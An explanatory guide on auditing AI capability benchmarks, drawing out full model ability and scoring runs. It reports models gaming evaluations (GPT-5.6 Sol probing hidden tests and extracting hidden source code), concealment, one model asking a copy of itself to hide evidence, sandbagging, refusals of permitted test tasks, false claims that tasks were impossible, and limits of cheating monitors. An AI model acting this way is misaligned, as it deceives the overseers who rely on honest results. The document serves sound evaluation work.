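Time horizons need similar care. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the measure, found that horizons can differ by a large factor between kinds of task and between the groups of people used for comparison. Someone who knows a piece of software well will repair it faster than a newcomer, so the same model gets a shorter horizon when METR times the expert. A 12-hour horizon on software tasks is weak evidence that a model can do laboratory work that takes a person 12 hours.

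The direction of this bias depends on the claim the score is used to support. A score on tidy repairs will probably overstate how well a model could replace an engineer, while a test confined to one kind of task may miss a dangerous capability in another. To detect the bias, evaluators need evidence from outside the benchmark. They can ask practitioners to judge a sample of passing solutions, or check whether the score predicts performance on different tasks.

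### Private tasks and outside checking

OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks, which is the obvious remedy for contamination. But outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes. SWE-bench Pro's tasks were public, so one person could report serious faults a day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, months before OpenAI's own audit. FrontierMath's errors remained for a year and a half in a task set that was mostly secret.

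Some benchmarks can avoid the choice. FrontierMath Erdős, also from Epoch AI, consists of 68 published problems that were still open when Epoch AI chose them, so there was no answer to leak. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Epoch AI also compares the dates of later solutions with models' knowledge cutoffs. As of 29 October 2026, 17 of the problems had been solved, none before the knowledge cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested. The method still depends on each problem being stated correctly in Lean. Epoch AI reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that AI translated 18 of the 68 statements and that errors may remain.

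Few dangerous abilities can be tested this way, because no computer can check a plan for growing a virus. For the rest, the benefits of keeping the tasks secret outweigh the drawbacks, but the developer shouldn't be the only one to see them. The developer could let a few outside experts under confidentiality agreements examine a random sample and publish the error rate they find. It could also publish old tasks once it has replaced them.

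### An audit for a small team

OpenAI's two audits took at least 828 and 1,430 individual expert reviews. A team of three or four people can't match that, but it can learn a lot by reviewing about 100 tasks.

1. Run the reference solution to every task several times, in the same environment the models will use. If it ever fails, set the task aside. Then submit an empty answer, which should always fail.

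2. Choose about 50 tasks at random from the whole set and 50 that the best available model keeps failing. The random half gives an estimate of the overall error rate, while the failures are where overly strict tests will turn up. Include passes in the review, since lax tests are invisible to anyone who reads only failures.

3. Slip in ten tasks with deliberate errors. Second reviews of FrontierMath suggested an error rate of 1 in 20 when the real one was 42%, and a larger sample would not have helped much if the reviewers were missing most of the mistakes. If they catch only six of the ten planted errors, the real number of faults is probably well above the number they report.

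4. Have two people who know the subject judge each task separately, from the description, the tests and the reference solution. They should write down a verdict before they see the model's attempt or any AI-generated analysis, and a third person should settle disagreements. AI agents are useful for running code and flagging suspects across the whole set.

5. Probe for memory with the tools switched off. Give the model a task's name and first line, and ask for the rest and the solution. Search its chain of thought on passed tasks for details that nobody gave it.

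6. Count the tasks at each level of difficulty, along with the model's success rate there. Report the score as a lower bound if there are only a handful of tasks that the model usually fails.

7. Ask a practitioner to look at 20 passes and say which ones they would accept from a colleague.

8. Repair or remove the faulty tasks by a rule written down beforehand, then rescore every model on the same corrected set. Publish the old and new scores together, with the number of tasks changed and the reasons.

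If the reviewers find five faults in the 50 random tasks, the error rate for the full set could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%. That range is too wide for fine comparisons between models, but enough to show whether a score just below a capability threshold can be trusted.

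## Draw out the model's full ability

Even on sound tasks, a model can score far below its ability because of the evaluator's choice of prompt, tools, harness and budget. To close this elicitation gap, the evaluator has to find out which failures come from those choices. METR published a procedure for this in 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since written its own protocol. An evaluator who follows them is less likely to give up too early, though neither can prove that a model has no ability left to find.

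### METR's procedure

METR's guidelines aim to capture the abilities that other people could plausibly bring out of a model later, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work first. A thief, an employee or anyone who downloads the weights can train a model further, and some users of a popular product will find clever prompts. METR also worried that a developer might tweak a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping its wider abilities. This is harder to do when the evaluator tries to improve the model's performance.

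The evaluator starts with two separate sets of tasks, a development set for trying things out and a test set for the final score. Basic elicitation comes first and gives the model some fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, room to reason before it acts, a command line, and a way to handle tasks too long for its context (the text it can read at once). If several versions of the model or harness exist, the evaluator uses the strongest.

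Then the evaluator reads the failed attempts and sorts them. Some failures are spurious, meaning they are weak evidence of ability and a small, general fix removes them. For instance, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its tokens unused. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject could usually spot and correct such a mistake, which tends to recur in the same direction. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult concept. METR also recognises tradeoffs, where a fix helps on one task but may hurt on others. For example, an agent might check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Prompting it to hurry would solve that but could make it careless on other tasks.

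The evaluator works on all of these failures on the development set, using better prompts, a better harness or more training. This stage can end once the spurious failures are gone and the evaluator has addressed every major type. It can also end once the evaluator has addressed the five biggest types, if new ones keep appearing.

On the test set, the evaluator still corrects for spurious failures by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, patching the run and letting it continue, or counting the run as a success. Real failures stay in the score. The evaluator can treat tradeoffs the same way as spurious failures, or work on them during development and accept whatever remains.

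Sorting failures into real and spurious can change the result a lot. Suppose a model passes 10 of 40 test tasks, and 6 of its 30 failures are spurious. Counting those six as successes raises the score from 25% to 40%, which could put the model over a capability threshold. A company that wants a low score will therefore be tempted to call spurious failures real. METR addresses this by letting an outsider read the transcripts and check that every failed run has an explanation that the rules allow. It also treats a score that falls after reruns as evidence of gaming, and a low success rate on easy tasks as a sign of poor elicitation.

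The evaluators then have to allow for any ability they failed to draw out. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin covers what further elicitation would add. In METR's companion protocol for testing dangerous autonomy, the evaluator raises the measured score to account for later improvements and compares the result with the threshold. METR had only rough estimates of how large that adjustment should be. It had not yet run a full evaluation by these guidelines, which it called "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

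### Tune on some tasks, measure on others

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* applies ordinary experimental discipline to this work. Researchers establish a baseline so they can tell what a new prompt or tool added. They decide what kind of analysis to do, then run a small pilot. They fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and work through the known prompting techniques. They also record what didn't help so that colleagues don't repeat it. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

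The protocol also requires researchers to avoid data leakage, where information from the tasks used for the final score influences the tuning. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), draws on AISI's protocol and describes one way to do this. Researchers divide the tasks into three sets with no overlap. Two to five tasks are for exploring by hand, about 70–80% are for comparing prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% produce the reported score. Nobody looks at this last set until the tuning is over.

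The separation matters because picking the best of many prompts can overstate a model's ability. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 25 tasks, and every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. By luck alone, the model will pass about 17 tasks, or 68%, with the best prompt. An evaluator who reports that score overstates the true rate of 50%, and the advantage will vanish on new tasks. Overfitting can also cause an underestimate, because a set-up tailored too closely to the tuning tasks may do worse than a plainer one on new tasks.

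Only 20 to 30 out of 100 tasks count toward the final score, so the score is imprecise. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of tasks can tune on a much smaller share of them.

### What has changed since 2024

When METR wrote its guidelines, extra budget rarely helped, because agents soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. That changed in about November 2025, at least in cybersecurity, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI worked with Irregular, a company that runs its own cyber evaluations, and found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed.

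Evaluators therefore now focus more on how long an agent can keep working productively. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets. OpenAI gives outside evaluators advice on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, the agent software its customers use. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR aimed to set an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI might reach. Because there are now too many transcripts for people to read, evaluators also have language models scan them for refusals and cheating, but they still need to check a sample of the scanner's judgements by hand.

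### Prompts and tools

Prompts are the easiest thing to change. An evaluator can remove ambiguity, lay out the task in a format the model handles well, or supply general facts it lacks, such as the date or the number of tokens left. A person or another model can write the variants. The International Network wants evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

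Some settings have the same effect as a bad prompt. The reasoning effort may be too low, or the company hosting the model may be serving a compressed version or accepting shorter inputs. A quick comparison with the developer's published scores will often reveal these problems.

Tools can remove weaknesses that have little to do with the ability under test. A model that makes mistakes in long sums may get them right once it can run Python. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a set-up in which Astra could run its own code on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Astra wrote programs for each game to read the board, search for moves and plan ahead. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. The people who provided the human baseline had no such tools, so their scores are not a fair comparison.

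### The harness

In compaction, a harness summarises an agent's earlier work instead of deleting it. GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on OpenAI's cyber ranges, and OpenAI concluded that a harness without it would understate what some models can do.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) measured how two settings affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

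OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later got a similar result with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that even with reasoning effort set to "none", the Provider Adapter score was 34 points above the best Standard one. The 62.7% run also cost more than the 99.9% run, at about $26,000 compared with about $19,000.

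### Token budget

AISI's cyber-range study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found gains of up to 59% from a tenfold larger budget. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Performance rose roughly logarithmically with budget, so each doubling added about the same amount. Further gains of the same size therefore require ever larger additions to the budget, but AISI saw no plateau at the budgets it tried.

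AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that this range would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI found a similar effect on shorter cyber tasks. Models solved about 8% of these only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In both cases, an evaluator with a smaller budget would have recorded a failure and might have mistaken it for a lack of skill.

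Extra tokens don't help everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with larger budgets than evaluators usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
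| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets were already generous. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

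Newer models generally gained more from large budgets than older ones. A small budget can therefore hide progress as well as ability.

### Repeated attempts and the cost of a success

An evaluator can let a model resubmit its answer within one run, or start several fresh runs. McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmission raised scores on all five benchmarks in the table by 6.4 to 17.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they didn't.

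The larger gain is realistic only if the person using the model would get the same feedback. A hacker usually learns at once whether a break-in worked, while someone with a plan for growing a virus does not. Even in the runs without feedback, the researchers counted a success if any submission was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, the success rate fell on most benchmarks.

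If attempts are fresh, independent runs and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 64%, and raising it to 95% takes 59 attempts.

Under the same assumptions, if each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*, because *n* attempts cost *nc* and produce *np* successes on average. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so at a 5% success rate each success would cost about $200. A petty criminal could easily afford that, even though a 5% score might look harmless to a reader.

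That figure leaves out the cost of checking whether each attempt succeeded. If an expert check costs $500 per attempt, a success costs ($10 + $500)/0.05, or $10,200.

The assumption that attempts are independent often fails. A 5% success rate across 100 tasks might mean that the model has a 5% chance on every task, in which case 20 independent attempts at each would solve about 64% of them. It might also mean that the model always solves five tasks and never solves the other 95, so 20 attempts at each would still solve only 5%. If half the tasks have a 10% chance of success and the rest have none, 20 attempts at each will solve about 44%. Differences in difficulty can only lower the 64% figure. A missing tool can make every attempt fail. In a real attack, the first failure may alert the defenders, while a test range resets. An evaluator should run all 20 attempts on each task where the budget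 allows, and count the successes.

The same problem affects the choice between one long run and many short ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. An attacker could split 50 million tokens into 25 short runs, and the formula gives those a 72% chance of at least one success. That estimate holds only if a short run has some chance on the task in question. On a task that needs at least 10 million tokens, all 25 would fail. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and least where the agent had to build on its earlier actions.

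AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success at different budgets. It was high at small budgets, because very short runs rarely succeed, then fell as budgets grew, and rose again as hopeless runs used up more tokens. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget, which makes sense for estimating what an attacker could do cheaply. But that budget may be too small to show everything the model can do, since some of the hardest tasks need more tokens.

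### Helpful-only models and fine-tuning

A helpful-only model is best for a capability test, if the developer will supply one. Otherwise, an evaluator can try to jailbreak the public version or fine-tune it to stop refusing. Either method may leave some refusals in place, and the evaluator should report how many.

Fine-tuning can also strengthen the dangerous skill itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this to its downloadable model, gpt-oss, before release. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.

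METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, limited to those OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. Some would improve any fine-tuning test.

METR asked OpenAI to train gpt-oss on material more like ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, so that test could help decide whether a model counted as "High" capability. OpenAI added protocols to the training data into which o3 had inserted errors.

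METR also asked which failures came from refusals and which from lack of skill. OpenAI published results for a version trained only to stop refusing. Readers can compare it with the version also trained in dangerous skills to see how much that training added.

OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight as implemented and a ninth as partly addressed, because OpenAI never published clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training. Outsiders can examine how OpenAI trained the model but can't check how close the results came to the High thresholds.

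The conclusion also depends on the assumed attacker. OpenAI's threat model covered people with limited resources. It excluded, for example, a biology company that retrains the model heavily and then releases the new weights, although nothing would stop a company from doing that.

### One standard harness or the best one for each model

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is fairer. ARC Prize wants the same minimal interface for every company's model, so that differences in scores reflect differences between the models. It believes a truly general intelligence should be able to decide for itself which notes to keep. OpenAI replies that it trains and sells its models with retained reasoning and compaction, and that a test without these features doesn't reflect how people use the models.

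Astra's launch showed the danger of giving up the shared harness. According to The Next Web, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92 points. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the gap on the same harness was 55 points. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

But a standard set-up can bias results. A harness that discards private reasoning favours models that write good notes, and a fixed token budget can distort even the trend over time. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens when measuring progress on cyber tasks, to keep its results comparable. When it raised the limit to 50 million, the estimated time horizon of the best recent models (at an 80% success rate) rose from about 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. AISI also used the low limit because, as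 ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports, models succeeded so often without it that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

Decisions about safeguards should rest on the result from the strongest set-up, because an attacker has no reason to use the standard harness. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models, and ARC Prize now reports both results under separate labels. Both set-ups have to be scored the same way. If an evaluator can run only one and the question is whether a model is dangerous, the strongest set-up is the better choice, because underestimating the model is worse than having a score that is hard to compare.

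The developer's recommended set-up may not be the strongest one. A company wants a high score on a puzzle benchmark, but it would often prefer a low score on a hacking test. Outside evaluators should therefore try the developer's harness and one or two of their own. They can choose the harness that performs best on the tuning tasks, then use it to test the model on the remaining tasks.

### Objections to demanding standards

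Critics can fairly say that any fixed standard will soon be outdated. Evaluators of FrontierMath first allowed about 100,000 tokens per problem and later a million, and many models were still improving at 10 million. If a regulator had written the 100,000-token limit into a rule, companies could have complied with it while missing much of what their models could do.

A standard can avoid this by fixing the procedure and leaving the settings open. METR's main question, whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score, applies to any model. Its 2024 budget rule has also lasted well because it ties compute to human labour, with a budget worth at least twice the labour a task would need. For AISI's 20-hour cyber range, that comes to $4,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. AISI's most expensive runs of 50 million tokens cost less than $60, so 100 million tokens would cost at most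 about $120 at the same prices, and METR's rule would allow over 30 times as much. Flexible rules leave more room for a company to argue that it has done enough, so it makes sense to add a minimum that evaluators update often, such as a baseline run in the agent software that customers use.

The opposite complaint is that heavy elicitation overstates realistic threats. Few criminals have a helpful-only model, a team of engineers and unlimited compute. OpenAI's warning about oversized budgets in safeguard tests also applies here.

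The remedy is to match the elicitation to a specific type of attacker. AISI considers how well different malicious actors could apply elicitation techniques, how much they know about the subject, and what computing resources they have. An evaluator can then report success at several budgets, from one an amateur could afford to one closer to a state's. A large token budget is hardly heavy elicitation when a run costs $10, and prices tend to fall.

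The complaint does hold when testers give the model something that no attacker would have, such as confirmation that a dangerous protocol is correct. They should remove that help or label the result as an upper bound.

### When to stop

An evaluator can stop early if the model genuinely succeeds at enough tasks to cross the threshold. More elicitation could only raise the score, and the developer already has to act. METR also lets a developer skip further testing by treating the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

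Before claiming that the model falls short, the evaluator must also remove the spurious failures, make a serious attempt to fix the major causes of the remaining ones, and show that more tokens have stopped helping. McFadyen and colleagues describe growth as weak when performance rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in budget, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, 0.3 points is only one or two successes, so luck can easily hide a plateau or make one seem to exist.

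It is safer to look at the hardest tasks as well. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as its budget grows. A flat curve can still mislead if the harness loses information or a time limit ends runs early, so the evaluator should change the harness at least once and see whether the curve stays flat.

The evaluators also need to be able to say that they know of no method likely to improve the score by a large amount. METR doesn't expect them to rule out every lucky discovery, since someone else might try a hundred ideas and find one that works within a week. Ideally, a second team that did not work on the first attempt and has no stake in the release date would test the claim by trying to beat the score. A model that deliberately hides its ability could still defeat this check, so evaluators need separate tests for that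 behavior.

Evaluators often run out of money or time before the score stops rising. They should then report the score as a lower bound, along with the largest budget they tried, how fast the score was still rising at that budget, and the methods they didn't test. If the score is just below a capability threshold and still rising, the developer should act as if the model had crossed it.

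## Score the runs and state the uncertainty

A program usually marks each run as a pass or a failure, and the evaluator reports the share that passed. The pass rate doesn't show why a run passed or failed. A model that refused to start scores zero, as does one that worked for hours and got stuck, while a model that copied the answer gets the same credit as one that worked it out. To tell these runs apart, somebody has to read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote, the tools it used and what those tools returned.

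### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025) describes runs of nine models on 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts at each task. Nothing in the pass rates looked wrong. Newer models solved more tasks, and the newest model from each of the two developers solved 55% of them at least once.

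Staff then read a sample of the failed runs and noticed that one model, B4, kept refusing. About 30% of its transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of its messages in those were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually typed this into the tool for submitting flags, which only checked whether an answer was right. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute decided it could not comment on B4's ability to solve tasks the model had never tried.

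B5, the newest model from the same developer, had a milder form of the problem. About 10% of its transcripts contained a refusal, and 31% contained a warning that the run had broken the developer's usage policy. B5's score, one of the two best in the study, may therefore have been too low.

Other models gave up without refusing. They said the task was impossible, asked the user for help, or summarised their progress and stopped using tools. One wrote a long farewell that began "My dearest friend". Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the harness was designed for a tool call in every message. Whenever a message had none, the harness prompted the model to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the transcript the model had to read. The reasoning models from the other developer hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the institute had set it to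 "high".

The institute didn't fix these problems and rerun the tests, so nobody knows how much the scores would have risen. It recommends that evaluators look for evidence that a test measured what they intended, use more than one method to check, and publish the results of those checks with the score.

### Five kinds of run

For scoring purposes, most runs belong to one of five groups.

| Kind of run | What the transcript contains | What to do with the score |
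|---|---|---|
| Real success | The agent solved the task by a route the rules allow | Count a pass |
| Cheating | The agent found the answer, fooled the scorer or used a forbidden method | Depends on the claim, as discussed below |
| Refusal | The agent declined, or avoided the work | Rerun with a helpful-only model or a better prompt; otherwise report the run as missing evidence |
| Environment fault | A tool, file or connection failed | Repair it and rerun |
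| Real failure | The agent tried, with working tools and enough tokens, and got it wrong | Count a failure |

Passing runs need to be read as well as failing ones, because some passes come from cheating. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, METR, the American government's testing centre and elsewhere, recommends starting with successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that hit a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

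The boundary between refusal and real failure is the hardest to draw. Dubois and colleagues sorted refusals on a set of hacking tasks and found agents that abandoned the work, claiming the challenge was unsolvable or the test environment was faulty. They counted these as indirect refusals. But an agent that has tried everything it knows and says so has really failed, and sometimes the environment is faulty. Rerunning the task with a prompt to keep going will often settle the question. If the agent then makes progress, the first result was a poor measure of its ability.

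Some agents refuse at first and comply later, so a reviewer who stops reading at the first refusal will misclassify the run. However evaluators score refusals, they should publish how many there were. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report how many samples were compromised by refusals, which lets readers work out how much the score could change.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

Cheating can change a result far more than refusals did in AISI's study. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and produced three estimates of the model's time horizon, but trusted none of them.

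OpenAI had given METR good access by the standards of the time. METR could use the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness and updated answers to a risk questionnaire that METR had used in an earlier pilot. METR then ran Sol on its standard suite of software tasks.

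METR counts both exploiting bugs and using strategies the task disallows as cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same simple harness. In one task, it used trial submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR's normal rule is to mark such runs as failures. It also calculated what would happen under two other rules.

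| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three figures come from the same runs, and the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. The lowest would put Sol slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The upper end of the interval for the middle figure is about five and a half years of full-time work.

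METR's suite can't reliably measure above 16 hours, which rules out the 270-hour estimate and makes the 71-hour estimate doubtful. Discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The 11.3-hour estimate depends on which cheating runs METR caught and on its decision to count them as failures. The true value could be even lower, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success.

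METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not think Sol could fully automate AI research or that Sol met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own measurement had failed, METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusions are plausible, since a sudden leap would probably have appeared in those scores too, but they rely partly on numbers from the company METR was checking.

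METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught incidents, which OpenAI reported to METR. METR reasoned that a worse tendency, such as systematically seeking power, would probably have been noticed too. This argument works only while models are bad at hiding things. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. In one incident, a model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal the evidence.

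### Why GPT-5.4 was an easier case

The same correction did less damage to METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, which fell from about 13 hours to about 6.

Both GPT-5.4 estimates are within the range that METR's suite can measure, and they differ by a factor of about two. METR's confidence intervals often extend that far in each direction. A reader can therefore say that GPT-5.4 completes software tasks of several hours about half the time, and the rule for treating cheating has little effect on that conclusion. For Sol, the choice of rule moves the estimate from a long working day to nearly seven working weeks or more.

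Cheating may become more common as models improve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

Published cheating rates are hard to compare because evaluators disagree about what to count. AISI counts a run when the model leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, doesn't require an explicit rule. It counts a run when the model finds information that gives away the solution, or exploits the scoring program without doing the task in the intended spirit. CAISI attributed a successful solution to cheating in at least 0.3%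 of runs on the hacking benchmark Cybench and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Those rates would barely affect a score, but Sol's cheating rate made METR's usual measurement unusable.

### Fail the run, discard it or repeat it

The pass rate depends on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 runs, with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 cases of cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the pass rate is 40%. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, it is 40 out of 70, or 57%. If cheating counts as success, it is 70%.

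Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed if it had followed the rules. This scoring rule suits comparisons between models, since it removes the reward for cheating and the evaluator can apply it to every model. It is less suitable for safety decisions, because a model may take a shortcut simply because it is quicker, and failing a run that the model could have completed within the rules can hide a dangerous ability.

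Counting cheating as success, by contrast, can overstate a model's ability, since many models will cheat on a task they can't do. It has some justification in a hacking test, where breaking into the scoring program may take the skill that worries people. Even then, the evaluator should report the break-in separately, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task as set.

Discarding the cheating runs assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done about as well on them as it did on the honest ones. If a model cheats mainly when it gets stuck, it would have failed the discarded runs, and 57% is too high. If it cheats on every attempt at a task, the task drops out of the results, as happened with several of Sol's long tasks.

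The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, provided the repair leaves the task as hard as before. METR did this kind of maintenance in January 2026, when it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, partly because some were easy to reward-hack. Repeating an unchanged task until the model doesn't exploit the loophole is no better than discarding the runs where it does. The evaluator still keeps only the runs without reward hacking, and the repeats cost more.

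Changing the instructions takes little effort and may also help, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. But a model told sternly not to cheat might cheat in ways that are harder to spot, so reviewers still need to check the runs carefully.

METR says a time horizon evaluation already takes at least one or two weeks, so an evaluator may not have time to repair everything before a release. In that case, it should publish both the 40% and 70% scores. If the developer's capability threshold is above 70% or below 40%, how cheating is scored doesn't affect the decision. If the threshold is in between, the evaluator should repair the tasks that could determine whether the score reaches it, and until then the developer should act as if the model had crossed it.

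### What automated graders add

AISI had 6,390 transcripts, many of them 10,000 words long. If all were that long, one person reading full-time would need about two years to read them. Evaluators therefore use software to pick out the runs that people should read.

Keyword searches are the simplest method. They found B4's refusals because the model repeated itself, but they work badly when models vary their phrasing. Dubois and colleagues searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" and missed some clear refusals, so they had a language model sort the transcripts into four defined categories, ranging from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 runs that a researcher had labelled by hand, the language model's choice matched the researcher's label 99% of the time.

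Most refusals are fairly obvious to a reader, but cheating can look like ordinary work to anyone who doesn't know the intended solution. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) therefore describes a grader that gives three language models the intended solution, along with the transcript, the original score and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples. Each model outputs an explanation, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reports a case when the average confidence is at least 5.

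Dubois and colleagues found that their graders sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it. Other graders refuse to assess the material, or report something that isn't in the transcript, so it helps to require them to cite message numbers. Graders also tend to overlook things in the middle of a long text, and some favour longer answers or answers from models similar to themselves. A grader that works well can stop working when the evaluator switches to a newer model, so it needs to be checked against human labels again after each change.

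Splitting the transcript into pieces reduces some of these errors and introduces others. The UK AI Security Institute got more reliable results when its grader read one message at a time. But this method could miss a cheat that takes five innocent-looking steps. The grader also didn't read the models' private reasoning or their tool calls. Checking 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement cost about £30, so one check of the whole collection would have cost a little over £2,000.

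The hardest errors to find are the cases a grader misses. METR had started using language models to watch for cheating but had no reliable set of examples to test them on, so it built the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). The dataset contains hand-reviewed transcripts of reward hacking and sandbagging, along with harmless runs for comparison. AISI tested its own cheating monitor on cases that people had found by hand, which are probably easier than average because people had managed to find them. It treats the monitor's results as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases. The evaluator should therefore also read a random sample of runs that the grader passed as clean.

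METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers check the flagged runs before anyone changes a score. When a result could decide whether a model is released, people should make the final judgement on every run that could change the outcome.

### No successes in 60 attempts

Even perfectly sorted runs are only a sample of what a model might do. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 60 attempts, and every failure is real. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^60. That chance is 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%.

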